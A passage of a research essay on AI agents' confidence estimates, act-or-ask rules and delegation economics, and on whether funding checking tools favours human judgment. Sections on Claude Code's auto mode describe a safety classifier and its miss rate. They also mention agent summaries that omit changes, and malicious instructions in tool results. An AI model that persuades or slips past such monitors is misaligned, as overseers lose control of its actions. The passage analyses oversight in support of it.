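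Real agents' estimates can be further off than that. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) found that agents based on a Gemini model succeeded 22 percent of the time but, when asked after finishing their tasks, predicted success 77 percent of the time. An agent that estimated a 77 percent chance of success on every task would still ask under the rule above. If the penalty for an error were only 10, however, the threshold would drop to 0.75, and the agent would act alone every time and average −5.6. Telling the model in the study to look for bugs in its work reduced the overconfidence but didn't remove it. Before attempting a set of 1,140 coding tasks, every model tested in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) also overestimated its success rate.

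A developer can correct an agent's consistent overconfidence by lowering its confidence scores or raising the threshold. Neither fix helps if the agent reports nearly the same confidence when it succeeds as when it fails.

The rule also holds only if the helper is always right. If the helper is right with probability h, the agent should act alone when p is at least h − k/(B + L), so a helper who is right 95 percent of the time lowers the threshold from 0.9 to 0.85. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) covers a similar case where a person's answer doesn't always help. As the penalty for asking rises from 1 to 3 to 6, the robot's threshold drops from 0.82 to 0.59 to 0.24, and at a penalty of 10 the robot should never ask.

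If nobody is available, the agent can compare acting with stopping, which is worth 0. It should act when p is at least L/(B + L), or 0.8 in the example. *CATWAY* (2026) combines the three choices for robots with two thresholds. In the simplest case, the robot acts above the upper threshold, refuses below the lower one and asks in between.

### Models don't follow the rule on their own

Models seem to give little weight to the penalty for a wrong answer when deciding whether to answer. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models how many points they would lose for a wrong answer, from 0.1 to 100, and let them decline to answer for a score of zero. The models answered almost every question, even when the penalty was so high that declining most of them would have given a better expected score.

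Software that applied the threshold to the models' own stated confidence did better. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test, it raised the average score of each of the ten models at penalties of 10 or more. GPT-5 mini, for example, went from −0.54 to −0.09 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. Although the rule was sound, the models' stated confidence was too high, so all ten scores were still negative and refusing every question would have scored better.

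Agents can also ask for help too often. In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, You, Jia and colleagues (2026) let seven open-weight models either answer multiple-choice questions themselves or consult an expert for a deduction in points. At the largest deduction, a correct answer from the expert earned −0.5 points and a wrong answer from the model itself earned 0, so asking could only lose points. The models still asked in 21 to 94 percent of trials, depending on the model.

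All seven models asked the expert more often when they were less confident, but other information had much less effect. Raising the expert's stated accuracy from 60 to 95 percent when asking was free should have increased asking by 42 to 72 percentage points, but the actual changes ranged from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 6. Part of the problem is arithmetic. In a separate numerical task, the models chose the better action 59 to 69 percent of the time when they had to calculate the expected scores from accuracies and costs, and 83 to nearly 100 percent when the prompt gave them those scores.

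A developer can leave that calculation to ordinary software. In a trivia task with eight models, You and colleagues found that an external rule earned 0.18 to 0.27 more points per question than the models' own choices. But a version of the rule that used only each model's average accuracy, ignoring its confidence on the particular question, did at least as well.

### Training agents to state and use confidence

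Training can make an agent's stated confidence more useful to other agents. The clearest evidence comes from MASCAL, a method described in *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026). In MASCAL, one agent answers part of a question, or drafts a full answer, and sends a second agent its report with a probability that the answer is correct. The second agent can trust the report, search again or revise the answer.

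The first agent writes its answer and then a short analysis of how reliable it is. Software reads the probability from the model's scores for two designated tokens, H and L:

c = 1 / (1 + e^−(H − L))

Confidence is 0.5 when the scores are equal and about 0.88 when H scores 2 points higher. Training rewards correct answers and separately rewards the analysis with 1 minus the Brier score, so an agent that gives a wrong answer with 0.9 confidence receives 0.19 for its analysis. Another training term adjusts the probability directly.

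The developers then freeze the first agent and train the second on the first agent's actual reports, including the wrong ones. To find where the second agent relies on the confidence value, software hides the value and measures how much the probability of each generated token changes. Training gives more weight to the tokens whose probabilities change most.

The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over several test sets. Every agent used the same 8-billion-parameter model. In "handoff", the second agent continues the first one's web research. In "fusion", it combines two reports. In the two review tasks, it checks a complete answer.

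| System | Handoff | Fusion | Logic review | Maths review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained agents, no confidence passed | 47.5 | 54.8 | 73.9 | 72.9 |
| MASCAL | 59.0 | 61.5 | 76.6 | 78.7 |
| MASCAL, confidence hidden | 50.0 | 55.0 | 76.3 | 77.4 |
| MASCAL, random confidence | 49.3 | 54.8 | 73.9 | 73.1 |

Agents trained with MASCAL scored 2.7 to 11.5 points higher than agents trained without it. Hiding only the confidence value from the second agent lowered accuracy by 9 points on handoff and 6.5 on fusion, and by only 1.3 on maths and 0.3 on logic. This test could exaggerate the value's importance, because the second agent had learned to expect it. But on handoff and fusion, the two research tasks, accuracy fell to about the level of agents that never had the value, so most of the gain there seems to depend on it.

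In the review tasks, most of the gain remained when the value was hidden, so it probably came from better-trained agents. A reviewer can often judge a mathematical solution from its steps without being told how reliable it is. But random values still lowered maths accuracy by 5.6 points, which shows that the reviewer was reading the value even though it hardly needed it.

Passing a poor confidence estimate to another agent can be worse than passing none. When Fan and colleagues trained the second agent without directly adjusting the probability, fusion accuracy fell to 51.8 percent, below the 54.8 percent of the system that passed no confidence.

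MASCAL's confidence in its final answer was also useful, though much more for identifying which answers to trust than for helping the system repair the others. On the 20 percent of questions where it was most confident, it was right 86 to 97 percent of the time, depending on the task. Sending the 20 percent where it was least confident back for another round of research raised overall accuracy by only 0.7 points.

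### Confidence in agent debates

In a debate, several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. If all the agents are copies of one model and give every answer equal weight, theory predicts that debate will not, on average, move them towards the correct answer. Giving more weight to confident answers should help if those answers are more often right.

In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that agents "may ignore confidence cues" even when these are well calibrated. The researchers therefore trained two small models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 and to use other agents' ratings. Five copies of Qwen 2.5 7B, debating for five rounds, scored 84.7 percent on school mathematics in ordinary debate, worse than a single copy's 90.8 percent. After training to give and use confidence ratings, they scored 91.0 percent.

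The most useful comparison is with agents trained to pick the best answer without any reward for calibrated confidence. When both versions started from a varied set of answers, confidence training added about 2.0 points on average for Qwen and 1.3 for Llama 3.1 8B across the eight published scores. These gains are smaller than most of MASCAL's. Zhu and colleagues also didn't hide or randomise the ratings, so the agents may simply have become better at answering. That possibility is worth taking seriously because most of the gain on MASCAL's review tasks remained without the rating.

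### Knowing that a run is failing, but not where to step in

Long tasks are harder than a single handoff because an agent may need help at any of dozens of steps. In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) took 1,864 runs by two open-weight agents that operated simulated apps, did household tasks or shopped online. They tested each step except the last separately, inserting one message there and letting the agent continue to the end. The message gave one of four kinds of help: a prompt to reflect, feedback from a critic, the next action from a stronger model, or advice based on past failures. Testing all four produced about 82,000 continuations.

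Uncertainty estimates helped identify failing runs. On the app tasks, a classifier that combined 14 of them rated a failing run as riskier than a successful one up to 73 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent. But no single estimate reliably showed where in a run help would do the most good. Even the best one's ranking of the steps in a failed run had almost no relation to the benefit of intervening at each step, with a typical correlation of 0.15 when the help was advice based on past failures. The estimates that best identified failing runs weren't the best at finding the steps where help was useful.

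Looking for the agent's first mistake didn't identify the best time to intervene either. In runs that could be rescued, a judge usually placed the first error in the last third of the run, but intervening helped most around the middle.

Unneeded help lowered agents' scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, intervening at a random step in a successful app run reduced the average score by up to 0.14 for the Gemma agent and 0.32 for the Qwen agent.

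The act-or-ask rule leaves out this damage because it assumes that asking always leads to success. Suppose instead that help rescues a share r of runs that would have failed and ruins a share d of those that would have succeeded. Help is then worthwhile when:

(1 − p)r − pd > k / (B + L)

When r = 1 and d = 0, this reduces to the original rule. If help rescues 30 percent of failing runs (r = 0.3) and ruins 10 percent of successful ones (d = 0.1), the agent in the earlier example should accept it only when p is below 0.5, rather than 0.9. An agent that asks for such help whenever it has a little doubt would do worse than one that continues without it.

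Li and colleagues therefore trained a policy, VoS, to predict the benefit of help at each step from the recorded continuations. VoS intervenes only when the predicted benefit passes a threshold. They set this threshold to limit how many successful runs VoS disturbs. VoS improved on unassisted agents in all 12 combinations of task, agent and timing, by an average of 7.8 points. It beat the strongest of five earlier methods by an average of 2.9 points.

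The gains varied widely. The Qwen agent gained 25.9 and 18.6 points on household tasks, and without those two results the average gain would be 4.9. In the second result, the agent went from 52.5 to 71.1 percent, but helping in every run would have brought it to 69.0, so most of the gain came from the help itself rather than from deciding when to give it. On the app tasks, helping in every run lowered the same agent's result by 9.9 points, while VoS raised it by about one.

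Self-rating was a poor substitute for the other estimates. Gemma's self-rated confidence was exactly 1.0 at 86 percent of its steps, which would prevent a request for help at those steps under any version of the rule. On the app tasks, a policy trained on these ratings alone gained at most about a third as much as VoS.

### How far the results carry over

MASCAL and VoS both rely on training for the kind of task they were tested on. An evaluation by Lin and colleagues shows why developers can't assume that an untrained agent's confidence will be as useful. They asked agents to estimate their chance of success at every step, and compared the estimates with a baseline that used only the number of steps taken.

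In household tasks of up to 50 steps, the baseline predicted success much better than the agents' own forecasts did. It ranked a successful run above a failing one about 76 percent of the time for Qwen3.5-9B and 77 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, because long runs usually fail. The agents' forecasts did so 53 and 29 percent of the time, respectively. Llama's forecast was worse than chance, so a monitor that relied on it would have favoured the failing runs.

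Results differed on questions that took about three steps of research. Qwen 2.5 32B's stated confidence ranked runs slightly better than the step count did, but the difference was too uncertain to establish an advantage. Gemini 3.1 Pro's confidence ranked them clearly better, but the model was overconfident at every step. Whether a developer learns anything new from stated confidence therefore depends on the agent and the task.

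All four agents were overconfident late in their runs, when a warning would matter most. In the last ten steps of the household tasks, Qwen overstated its chance of success by 42 percentage points and Llama by 83. Both also stated about 85 percent confidence in their first mistaken action, and only 8 to 10 percent of the runs with a mistake succeeded.

Multiplying the confidence of individual steps can give the wrong chance of success for a whole run, even when each step's confidence is accurate, because errors tend to occur together. If 20 steps were independent and each had a 95 percent chance of success, all of them would succeed 36 percent of the time. For Qwen, multiplying the actual success rates of the first 20 steps gave 49 percent, but 62 percent of runs completed those steps without an error.

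Agents' apparent self-knowledge may partly be a sense of which tasks are hard. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) found that untrained agents' confidence separated success from failure 74 to 88 percent of the time across different tasks, but only about 65 percent of the time across attempts at the same task. Within a task, the number of steps taken was a better predictor, at 68 to 75 percent. An agent's confidence might therefore help it decide which of the 500 reports to leave for the physician, but would help less in deciding whether to restart one of them.

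Lin and colleagues didn't test trained methods such as MASCAL or VoS, so their results don't contradict the gains reported for those methods. MASCAL's experiments used small models and questions with known answers, and VoS needs recorded outcomes for each new combination of task, agent and type of help. Neither set of experiments included a leading closed model. The reported gains apply to the conditions tested, and a developer working under different ones would need to measure the benefit again.

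### Confidence work for agents and for readers

The same uncertainty estimate can control a system or inform a person. Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* that a control signal has to work reliably with thresholds, while a signal for people has to be faithful and easy to interpret.

Improving uncertainty estimates can help both agents and people. The training that made MASCAL's second agent search more after a doubtful report also produced a final probability that a physician could use to decide which answers to check. Better calibration would help an agent apply the act-or-ask rule, and would also help a person who sees the same number.

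Other work serves mainly agents. It includes step-by-step estimates that people never see, policies for choosing where to intervene, methods for training one agent to use another's confidence, and software that compares the drawbacks of acting with those of asking. This work may give readers better answers, but it doesn't help them judge those answers.

How a system obtains a probability can also matter to an agent, even when a reader would see no difference on the screen. In the logic task, Fan and colleagues compared the probability read from the two tokens with one that the model wrote out as text. The token probability was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one 75 percent of the time. For the written probability, the figure was about 50 percent, which is no better than chance.

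Choosing how to display uncertainty, such as with a percentage or a coloured label, helps only human readers if the underlying number stays the same. Hedged wording is an exception because other models can read it too.

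## Does investing in these components favour human judgment over autonomous agents?

Several of these components help agents as well as readers, so it is not obvious that funding them fits a strategy of differential development.

### What differential development claims

The idea comes from work in the early 2000s on technologies that could wipe out humanity. Nobody can reliably ban a technology that is feasible and profitable, especially if people can build it without large factories or rare materials. But governments and funders can influence how fast technologies arrive and in what order. The original proposal was to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. In biotechnology, for example, vaccines and antiviral drugs should come before new biological weapons.

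Under that proposal, a development that helps attackers and defenders equally is neutral, and so is a component that helps human reviewers and agents equally. The comparison with weapons is limited, because most agents do ordinary, useful work. The original list of technologies worth speeding up even included superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), because it could help with other dangers.

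A later academic version of the principle is more cautious. It recommends changing the relative timing of technologies so that some reduce the risks of others, which depends on someone being able to predict those risks and influence the timing. The forum post *differential technology development preprint on the concept* describes this version as probably the first academic article to set out the principle comprehensively. The article covers defensive technologies, safety technologies and safer substitutes. A better display of sources is closest to a safety technology, because it makes an AI system's output less risky to rely on.

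### The case for funding AI tools for judgment

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) makes the fullest argument for applying this idea to AI tools. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, wants to speed up the development of tools that help people understand events, coordinate and deal with specific dangers. It expects that extra investment could bring some of these tools forward by only weeks, and others by many months or even years. It recommends methods such as collecting specialised data, improving scaffolds and building better interfaces. It suggests that around 30 percent of people working on existential risk should focus on this area now.

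Forethought's *Design Sketches* (February 2026) proposes tools for tracing where claims came from and looking up a speaker's track record. Qureshi's *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, makes a similar but more cautious case. The organisation would like a few hundred people to work on such tools, but warns that some projects will achieve little or do harm.

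Applied to citations, provenance and confidence signals, the argument needs four premises:

1. The components improve human judgment.
2. They add less to the performance of autonomous agents.
3. The investment adds something that companies would not supply anyway, or not as soon.
4. Better checking does not lead people to delegate so much that the gain is lost.

If the four premises were independent and each had an 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be only 41 percent.

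### Improving human judgment

Sources can help people decide correctly, as they did in the experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues. But people seldom open them in ordinary use, so a funder could spend a lot on better citations that hardly anyone reads.

The best reply is that people open few sources partly because checking takes a lot of effort. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) propose visual markers that would distinguish, for example, a claim based on peer-reviewed consensus from one based on a collection of blogs. Readers could understand these markers without opening the sources. The researchers, who work at Google, also want schools to teach people to question AI output.

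Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that explanations can increase over-reliance and that provenance doesn't show whether a source is trustworthy. The first premise is therefore more plausible for displays that make good evidence easier to check than for explanations or extra links in general.

### Adding less to agents

The second premise is doubtful for the underlying signals, because trained agents have benefited from both confidence values and rewards for well-supported claims. The premise could still hold for coloured labels or better page layouts, which agents usually don't see.

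However, even a tool made for people may also help automate their work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) presents an economic model that divides work by whether it can be measured. In this model, human checking remains a distinct kind of work only while it relies on judgment that nobody has turned into a measurement. Machines can do a check once it is measurable, as when a program has to pass an automatic test. A tool that turned a physician's judgment of a source into a reliable score would therefore also make that judgment something developers could automate.

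By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93 percent of these requests, and many stop paying close attention. Anthropic therefore built a classifier that can approve or block actions in the user's place. The company tested and tuned it on 52 risky actions from real sessions in which an employee had refused permission or someone had flagged the action afterwards. People's review decisions became data for an automatic reviewer. Catalini and colleagues use the term "Codifier's Curse" for the general problem that experts who record their judgment may help to train their replacements.

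Supporters of AI tools for judgment have two replies. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*, expect tools that are peripheral to AI research, such as automated negotiation, to have very little effect on overall AI progress. Where the effect is larger, they would treat it as a downside and weigh it against the benefit. Qureshi recommends choosing tools that don't feed dangerous capabilities. For example, forecasting tools might make AI systems better at planning, while fact-checking tools seem much safer.

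The second example is less reassuring than it looks, because a fact-checker that works well could become part of an agent's training. The rewards for well-supported claims in that example relied on a model checking claims against sources.

Some supporters don't want a strict separation. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest favouring agents built from language models and scaffolds over agents trained as a single system, because people can inspect the scaffold more easily. Marchal and colleagues propose that when one agent replies to another, it should list its sources and how it weighted them, with a third agent available to settle disagreements. For them, an agent that uses provenance well is part of the goal. A funder who wants to hold back agents in general would have to count that as a drawback.

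### What companies would build anyway

AI companies have commercial reasons to make their products reliable, and most leading chat systems already offer citations, so a grant could pay for something a company was about to release. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt add that outside funding might displace company spending, and that automation may soon make today's work cheap to repeat.

The value of funding a tool depends on how much sooner it arrives. Suppose a grant pays for a display that prevents 100 bad decisions a month, and a company would have released an equally good one nine months later. The grant's effect is then to prevent 900 bad decisions, however long people use the display afterwards. Forethought argues that even a short lead could matter when AI is improving quickly, particularly if a protective tool arrives before the danger it addresses.

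If companies already spend heavily on confidence estimates for agents, a small grant for similar research may add little for agents. A funder should therefore compare what the grant adds for people with what it adds for agents, not the component's total value to each.

Companies have weaker reasons to fund a display that makes people more sceptical of their products. In the PaperTrail study, the more detailed display lowered trust and usability ratings. Companies also have little reason to pay for experiments whose results competitors can use, such as a direct test of whether quoted passages help people catch more errors than links do. Outside money is better spent on such displays and experiments than on another citation feature.

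Catalini and colleagues give a broader reason for public funding. A company that deploys an unchecked agent keeps the profit, but other people bear part of the risk. They therefore recommend treating the tools and reference data needed for checking as public goods.

### When better checking leads to more errors

Suppose a clinic has 200 reports to process. An agent handles 100 of them and gets 10 wrong, and staff catch half of those errors. Staff do the other 100 by hand and make 2 mistakes, so 7 errors remain. A new display then helps staff catch 60 percent of the agent's errors. Encouraged by this, they give the agent all 200 reports. It gets 20 wrong and staff catch 12, so 8 errors remain, one more than before the display was added, even though staff now catch a larger share of the agent's errors.

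Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, show how this can happen even if everyone behaves rationally. In their model, a worker can do a task by hand, delegate it to an AI without checking, or delegate it and check the result. A worker who finds an error redoes the task. The chance of success after delegating and checking is:

p = p_a + (1 − p_a) × φ × p_w

Here p_a is the AI's chance of getting the task right, φ is the share of its errors that the worker catches, and p_w is the worker's own chance of getting the task right. The worker chooses the option with the highest payoff:

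Worker's payoff = b × p − ℓ × (1 − p) − effort

The worker gains b from a success and loses ℓ from a failure. The institution's payoff has the same form, but the institution usually has more at stake and bears only part of the worker's effort. In the paper's main example, the AI succeeds 65 percent of the time and the worker 75 percent. The worker gains 8 from success and loses 6 from failure. The institution gains 14 and loses 12, and bears 30 percent of the effort.

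A worker with checking ability α who spends effort s on checking catches a share φ = 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs) of the AI's errors. Because φ depends only on the product αs, a display that halves the effort needed to catch a given share of errors has the same effect as doubling α, up to the model's limit on effort. The table applies the formulas to a worker who needs 1.2 units of effort to do the task by hand.

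| Checking ability (α) | Worker's best choice | AI errors caught | Tasks done correctly | Worker's payoff | Institution's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Work by hand | – | 75.0% | 3.30 | 7.14 |
| 0.30 | Delegate and check | 28% | 72.5% | 3.36 | 6.61 |
| 0.40 | Delegate and check | 38% | 75.0% | 3.57 | 7.22 |
| 1.00 | Delegate and check | 61% | 81.0% | 4.30 | 8.74 |

In this model, a slightly better display can do harm even though a much better one would help. When α rises from 0.25 to 0.30, the worker switches to delegating because they value the 0.42 units of effort saved slightly more than the 2.5 points of accuracy lost. The institution loses more from the errors than it gains from the saved effort. A larger improvement in checking, to 0.40 or above, leaves both better off.

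The harm is limited to a fairly narrow range, between about 0.27 and 0.38 for this worker. Huang and colleagues also prove, under mild assumptions, that better checking never lowers the institution's payoff once a worker is delegating, so the loss comes only from the switch away from manual work. This is the best reply to the fear of over-delegation, because many people already use AI for the tasks that these displays support, but it is less reassuring for work that people still do themselves.

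The model is a simplification with one worker, one AI and payoffs chosen to illustrate the mechanism. Huang and colleagues also fit it to data from a clinician who read 38 chest X-rays under each condition. The clinician matched the experts on all 14 possible findings in 17 cases working alone and in 15 with AI help. The AI alone did so in 14 cases. AI help cut the time per case by about a third. These results fit the pattern of faster, less accurate work, but a difference of two cases is far too small to establish it.

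### Warranted delegation and unearned trust

The amount of delegation alone does not show whether something has gone wrong. In the table, the worker with a checking ability of 1.00 delegates, and this is warranted because both the worker and the institution gain.

Now suppose a worker who can't detect any errors believes the AI succeeds 70 percent of the time, when the true figure is 65 percent. The worker expects a payoff of 3.8 from delegating without checking and 3.3 from working by hand, so they delegate, but they receive only 3.1 on average. The institution's payoff falls from 7.14 to 4.9. An accurate confidence estimate could prevent this delegation through unearned trust.

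It wouldn't prevent the loss at a checking ability of 0.30, because that worker has no false beliefs. The worker knows how often the AI fails but still prefers to delegate because somebody else bears much of the harm. Employers can change this by giving workers a greater stake in the outcome or by rewarding careful checks.

Such rewards can be expensive. If the institution pays this worker half a unit for each unit of checking effort, accuracy rises from 72.5 to 74.8 percent, but the institution's payoff after the payment is still about 6.61. Huang and colleagues find that rewards for checking reduce the range of cases in which delegation lowers quality, but the effect of the rewards depends on the worker's ability.

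A more capable AI can also cause harmful delegation. If its success rate rises from 65 to 70 percent, the worker who can't detect errors will now find it worthwhile to delegate, and the share of tasks done correctly will fall from 75 to 70 percent. But once the AI is more accurate than the worker, delegating raises accuracy even if the worker never checks.

People may also lose skill over time, which the model leaves out. Forethought's *Project ideas* warns that if people can hand all their decisions to AI, they will have less reason to form accurate beliefs themselves. A physician who no longer reads trials might become worse at judging the passages the system quotes.

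### How people supervise agents

The best available usage data are in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers late 2025 and early 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions in Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. Among those with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newer users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

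Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each action, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when necessary. This is plausible, but the figures don't show whether people interrupted at the right moments. Only 32 percent of interruptions were to correct the agent or supply missing technical context, and 17 percent were because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start than those who gave up earlier.

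Delegation by Anthropic's own staff looks more warranted. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. However, these staff are expert users of their own company's product, and both the models and the software improved during that period. Less experienced customers might delegate just as much with worse results.

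People also seem to supervise agents less on harder work. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on highly complex ones. Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds. Claude Code makes up for some of this by asking more questions. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it.

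Of all the sampled actions, 73 percent appeared to have a person involved, and only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic couldn't see reviews done elsewhere. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can often test a result and undo a mistake, whereas a physician who acts on a wrong dose may be unable to do either.

The 93 percent acceptance rate for permission requests doesn't by itself show over-reliance, because most requests are probably harmless and a perfectly attentive user might accept just as many. Measuring over-reliance would require the acceptance rate for harmful requests. The developer Simon Willison, writing in August 2026, considers automatic approval better than constantly asking people to click "OK", but notes that it would still have failed to prevent the action in 11 percent of cases. In Anthropic's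 earlier test, the classifier let through 17 percent of the 52 risky actions. Anthropic says automatic approval is an improvement for people who had turned off permission requests, but arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviewed each request carefully.

### Plans, changes and screenshots

Coding agents give people several things to review besides permission requests. For example, an agent adding an allergies field to a clinic's booking page may first write a plan listing the files to change. Afterwards, it may provide a summary of its work and a screenshot of the new page. Version control software, which programmers use to record changes, can also produce a diff, a list of every line the agent added or removed.

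A plan lets the reviewer correct a misunderstanding before the agent spends an hour acting on it, but the agent may not follow the plan. A screenshot shows at a glance whether the new field is in the right place, but not whether the page saves the answer. The summary is quick to read, but the agent may leave out something that matters. If the agent also changed how the clinic stores phone numbers, the diff will show that change even if the summary doesn't mention it.

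The diff is the closest equivalent to quoted evidence, because software produces it from the files themselves. But it can run to thousands of lines, which few people will read closely. A more useful display might link each sentence of the summary to the lines that support it and separately list any changes the summary omits.

The design of Anthropic's auto mode gives another reason to be cautious about summaries. Auto mode removes the agent's own messages before a classifier judges an action, so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve something dangerous. The classifier was worse at spotting risky actions when it was also given those messages and the results returned by tools. Human reviewers who read the agent's summary before the diff might be persuaded in the same way.

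Hiding the tool results makes provenance harder to check. If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the job's number in a search or invented it. Anthropic accepts this drawback because tool results could also contain malicious instructions.

Auto mode also lets agents edit files inside the user's project without consulting the classifier, partly because people can review those edits later through version control. A reviewable diff can therefore let an agent act with less supervision, though how often users read the diff is unknown. Agents can use most of these materials too, for example by following the plan or looking at the screenshot to correct a crooked page.

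### When checking costs more than it is worth

How much a company delegates to agents depends on the cost of doing a task and the cost of checking the result. In the model by Catalini and colleagues, automating a task pays when an agent can do it for less than a person's wage, and checking the result pays only if it costs less than the company is willing to spend on it. Agents get cheaper as computing power and knowledge grow, but the cost of checking still depends on human time. As a result, more and more tasks are cheap for agents to do but too expensive for people to check.

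The cost of a check is:

c = w × t / S

Here w is the checker's hourly wage, t is how long the truth takes to become apparent, and S is the checker's experience. Experience reduces the time needed but may raise the wage by a larger factor. Suppose a junior reviewer earns $50 an hour and needs two hours to check a report, which costs $100. An expert with four times the experience needs half an hour but earns $250 an hour, so the check costs $125. If the company will spend only $110, it can't afford the expert, and the junior reviewer may miss the error.

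If checking is too expensive, the company may still use the agent without it, because the savings are immediate and much of the harm falls on others. *AI Debt* (2026) describes how people pass on AI output without checking it properly, leaving the judges, teachers, reviewers and colleagues who receive it to check it and correct the mistakes. The first user looks more productive only because nobody counts this extra work.

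In *AI productivity growth will not match the computer revolution*, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey makes a similar calculation for individual users, in which the net gain is the time saved on a draft minus the time spent making sure it is trustworthy. An AI assistant raised productivity by about 14 percent on average in customer support, where tasks were standardised and answers easy to evaluate. Where correctness is harder to judge, checking can use up the whole gain.

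On this view, a display that reduces checking time is valuable because it lets people make checks they would otherwise skip. But it also increases the use of agents. In the model by Catalini and colleagues, productive agent work equals agents' total capacity multiplied by the share of tasks that people can feasibly check. If agents could do 1,000 tasks and that share rises from 20 to 30 percent, productive agent work rises from 200 tasks to 300.

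Whether that counts against the investment depends on the funder's aim. It is a good result for a funder who wants agents to do only work that people can check, provided people actually check the extra tasks. A funder who wants fewer agents in use would see it as a failure, even if every display worked perfectly.

Catalini and colleagues doubt that using AI to check AI will solve the problem, since both systems may miss the same errors. They also worry that there will be too few reviewers in the future, because people learn to judge work by doing simpler versions of it, and agents are taking over much of that work. The model has not yet been tested against company data, so it explains why checking might limit automation but does not show by how much.

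### Comparing four investments

A funder could support better confidence estimates, better records linking claims to sources, displays that cut checking time, or training and rules for reviewers. The table gives a judgment of each, based on the evidence in this and earlier sections.

| Investment | Likely benefit to people | Spillover to agents | What nobody has measured well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better confidence estimates | Large if they identify the wrong answers, small or negative if they don't | High: agents can use them to decide when to search, ask or stop | Whether people make better decisions with them over months of real work |
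| Better claim-to-source records | Moderate: they make checks possible, but people still have to check | Moderate to high: developers can use them for training and automatic checks, though some uses restrict agents | Minutes saved per check, and how much citations alone improve agents |
| Displays that cut checking time | Potentially large, especially where evidence is good but hard to find | Low directly, but people may delegate more | Errors caught with quoted passages compared with links, and what people do with the time saved |
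| Training and rules for reviewers | Potentially large where people lack skill or have little reason to check | Low, unless developers use reviewers' decisions to train automatic checkers | How long training lasts, and whether required checks become a formality |

Confidence estimates are the weakest candidate for a funder who wants to favour people over agents. Reliable estimates would be very useful to a physician, but companies have strong reasons to develop them for agents anyway. It would make more sense to fund work that companies may neglect, such as testing whether readers understand the estimates.

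Source records have more varied effects, depending on who uses them. A funder could favour records that outside auditors can use, and pay for them in fields where mistakes are serious and companies see little profit. Marchal and colleagues warn that incomplete adoption could lead people to doubt genuine material that has no provenance label.

Displays that reduce checking time fit the aim of differential development better. They leave the underlying AI model unchanged and address the main reason people don't check. The risk is that people will delegate more. Based on Huang and colleagues' model, this seems most harmful when a display is only slightly better than the old one and people are still doing the work by hand, so a funder could begin with tasks that people already delegate.

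Of the four investments, only the one in training and rules can directly change a reviewer's incentives. Huang and colleagues find that extra training in checking helps workers most when they are poor at it, and helps less as they improve. Rules might require a second reviewer for irreversible actions, or set aside paid time for reading diffs. Requiring approval for every action would probably recreate the permission requests that people learned to click through.

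A useful first grant would fund an experiment that gives some teams a faster checking display and follows them for several months. It should measure the time spent, the amount delegated, and every error in the finished work, including errors in tasks done by hand. In the clinic example, a study that reported only the share of AI errors caught would have shown the improvement from 50 to 60 percent but not the rise in total errors from 7 to 8. The researchers could also run an agent with and without the same component, which would test the second premise along with the fourth.
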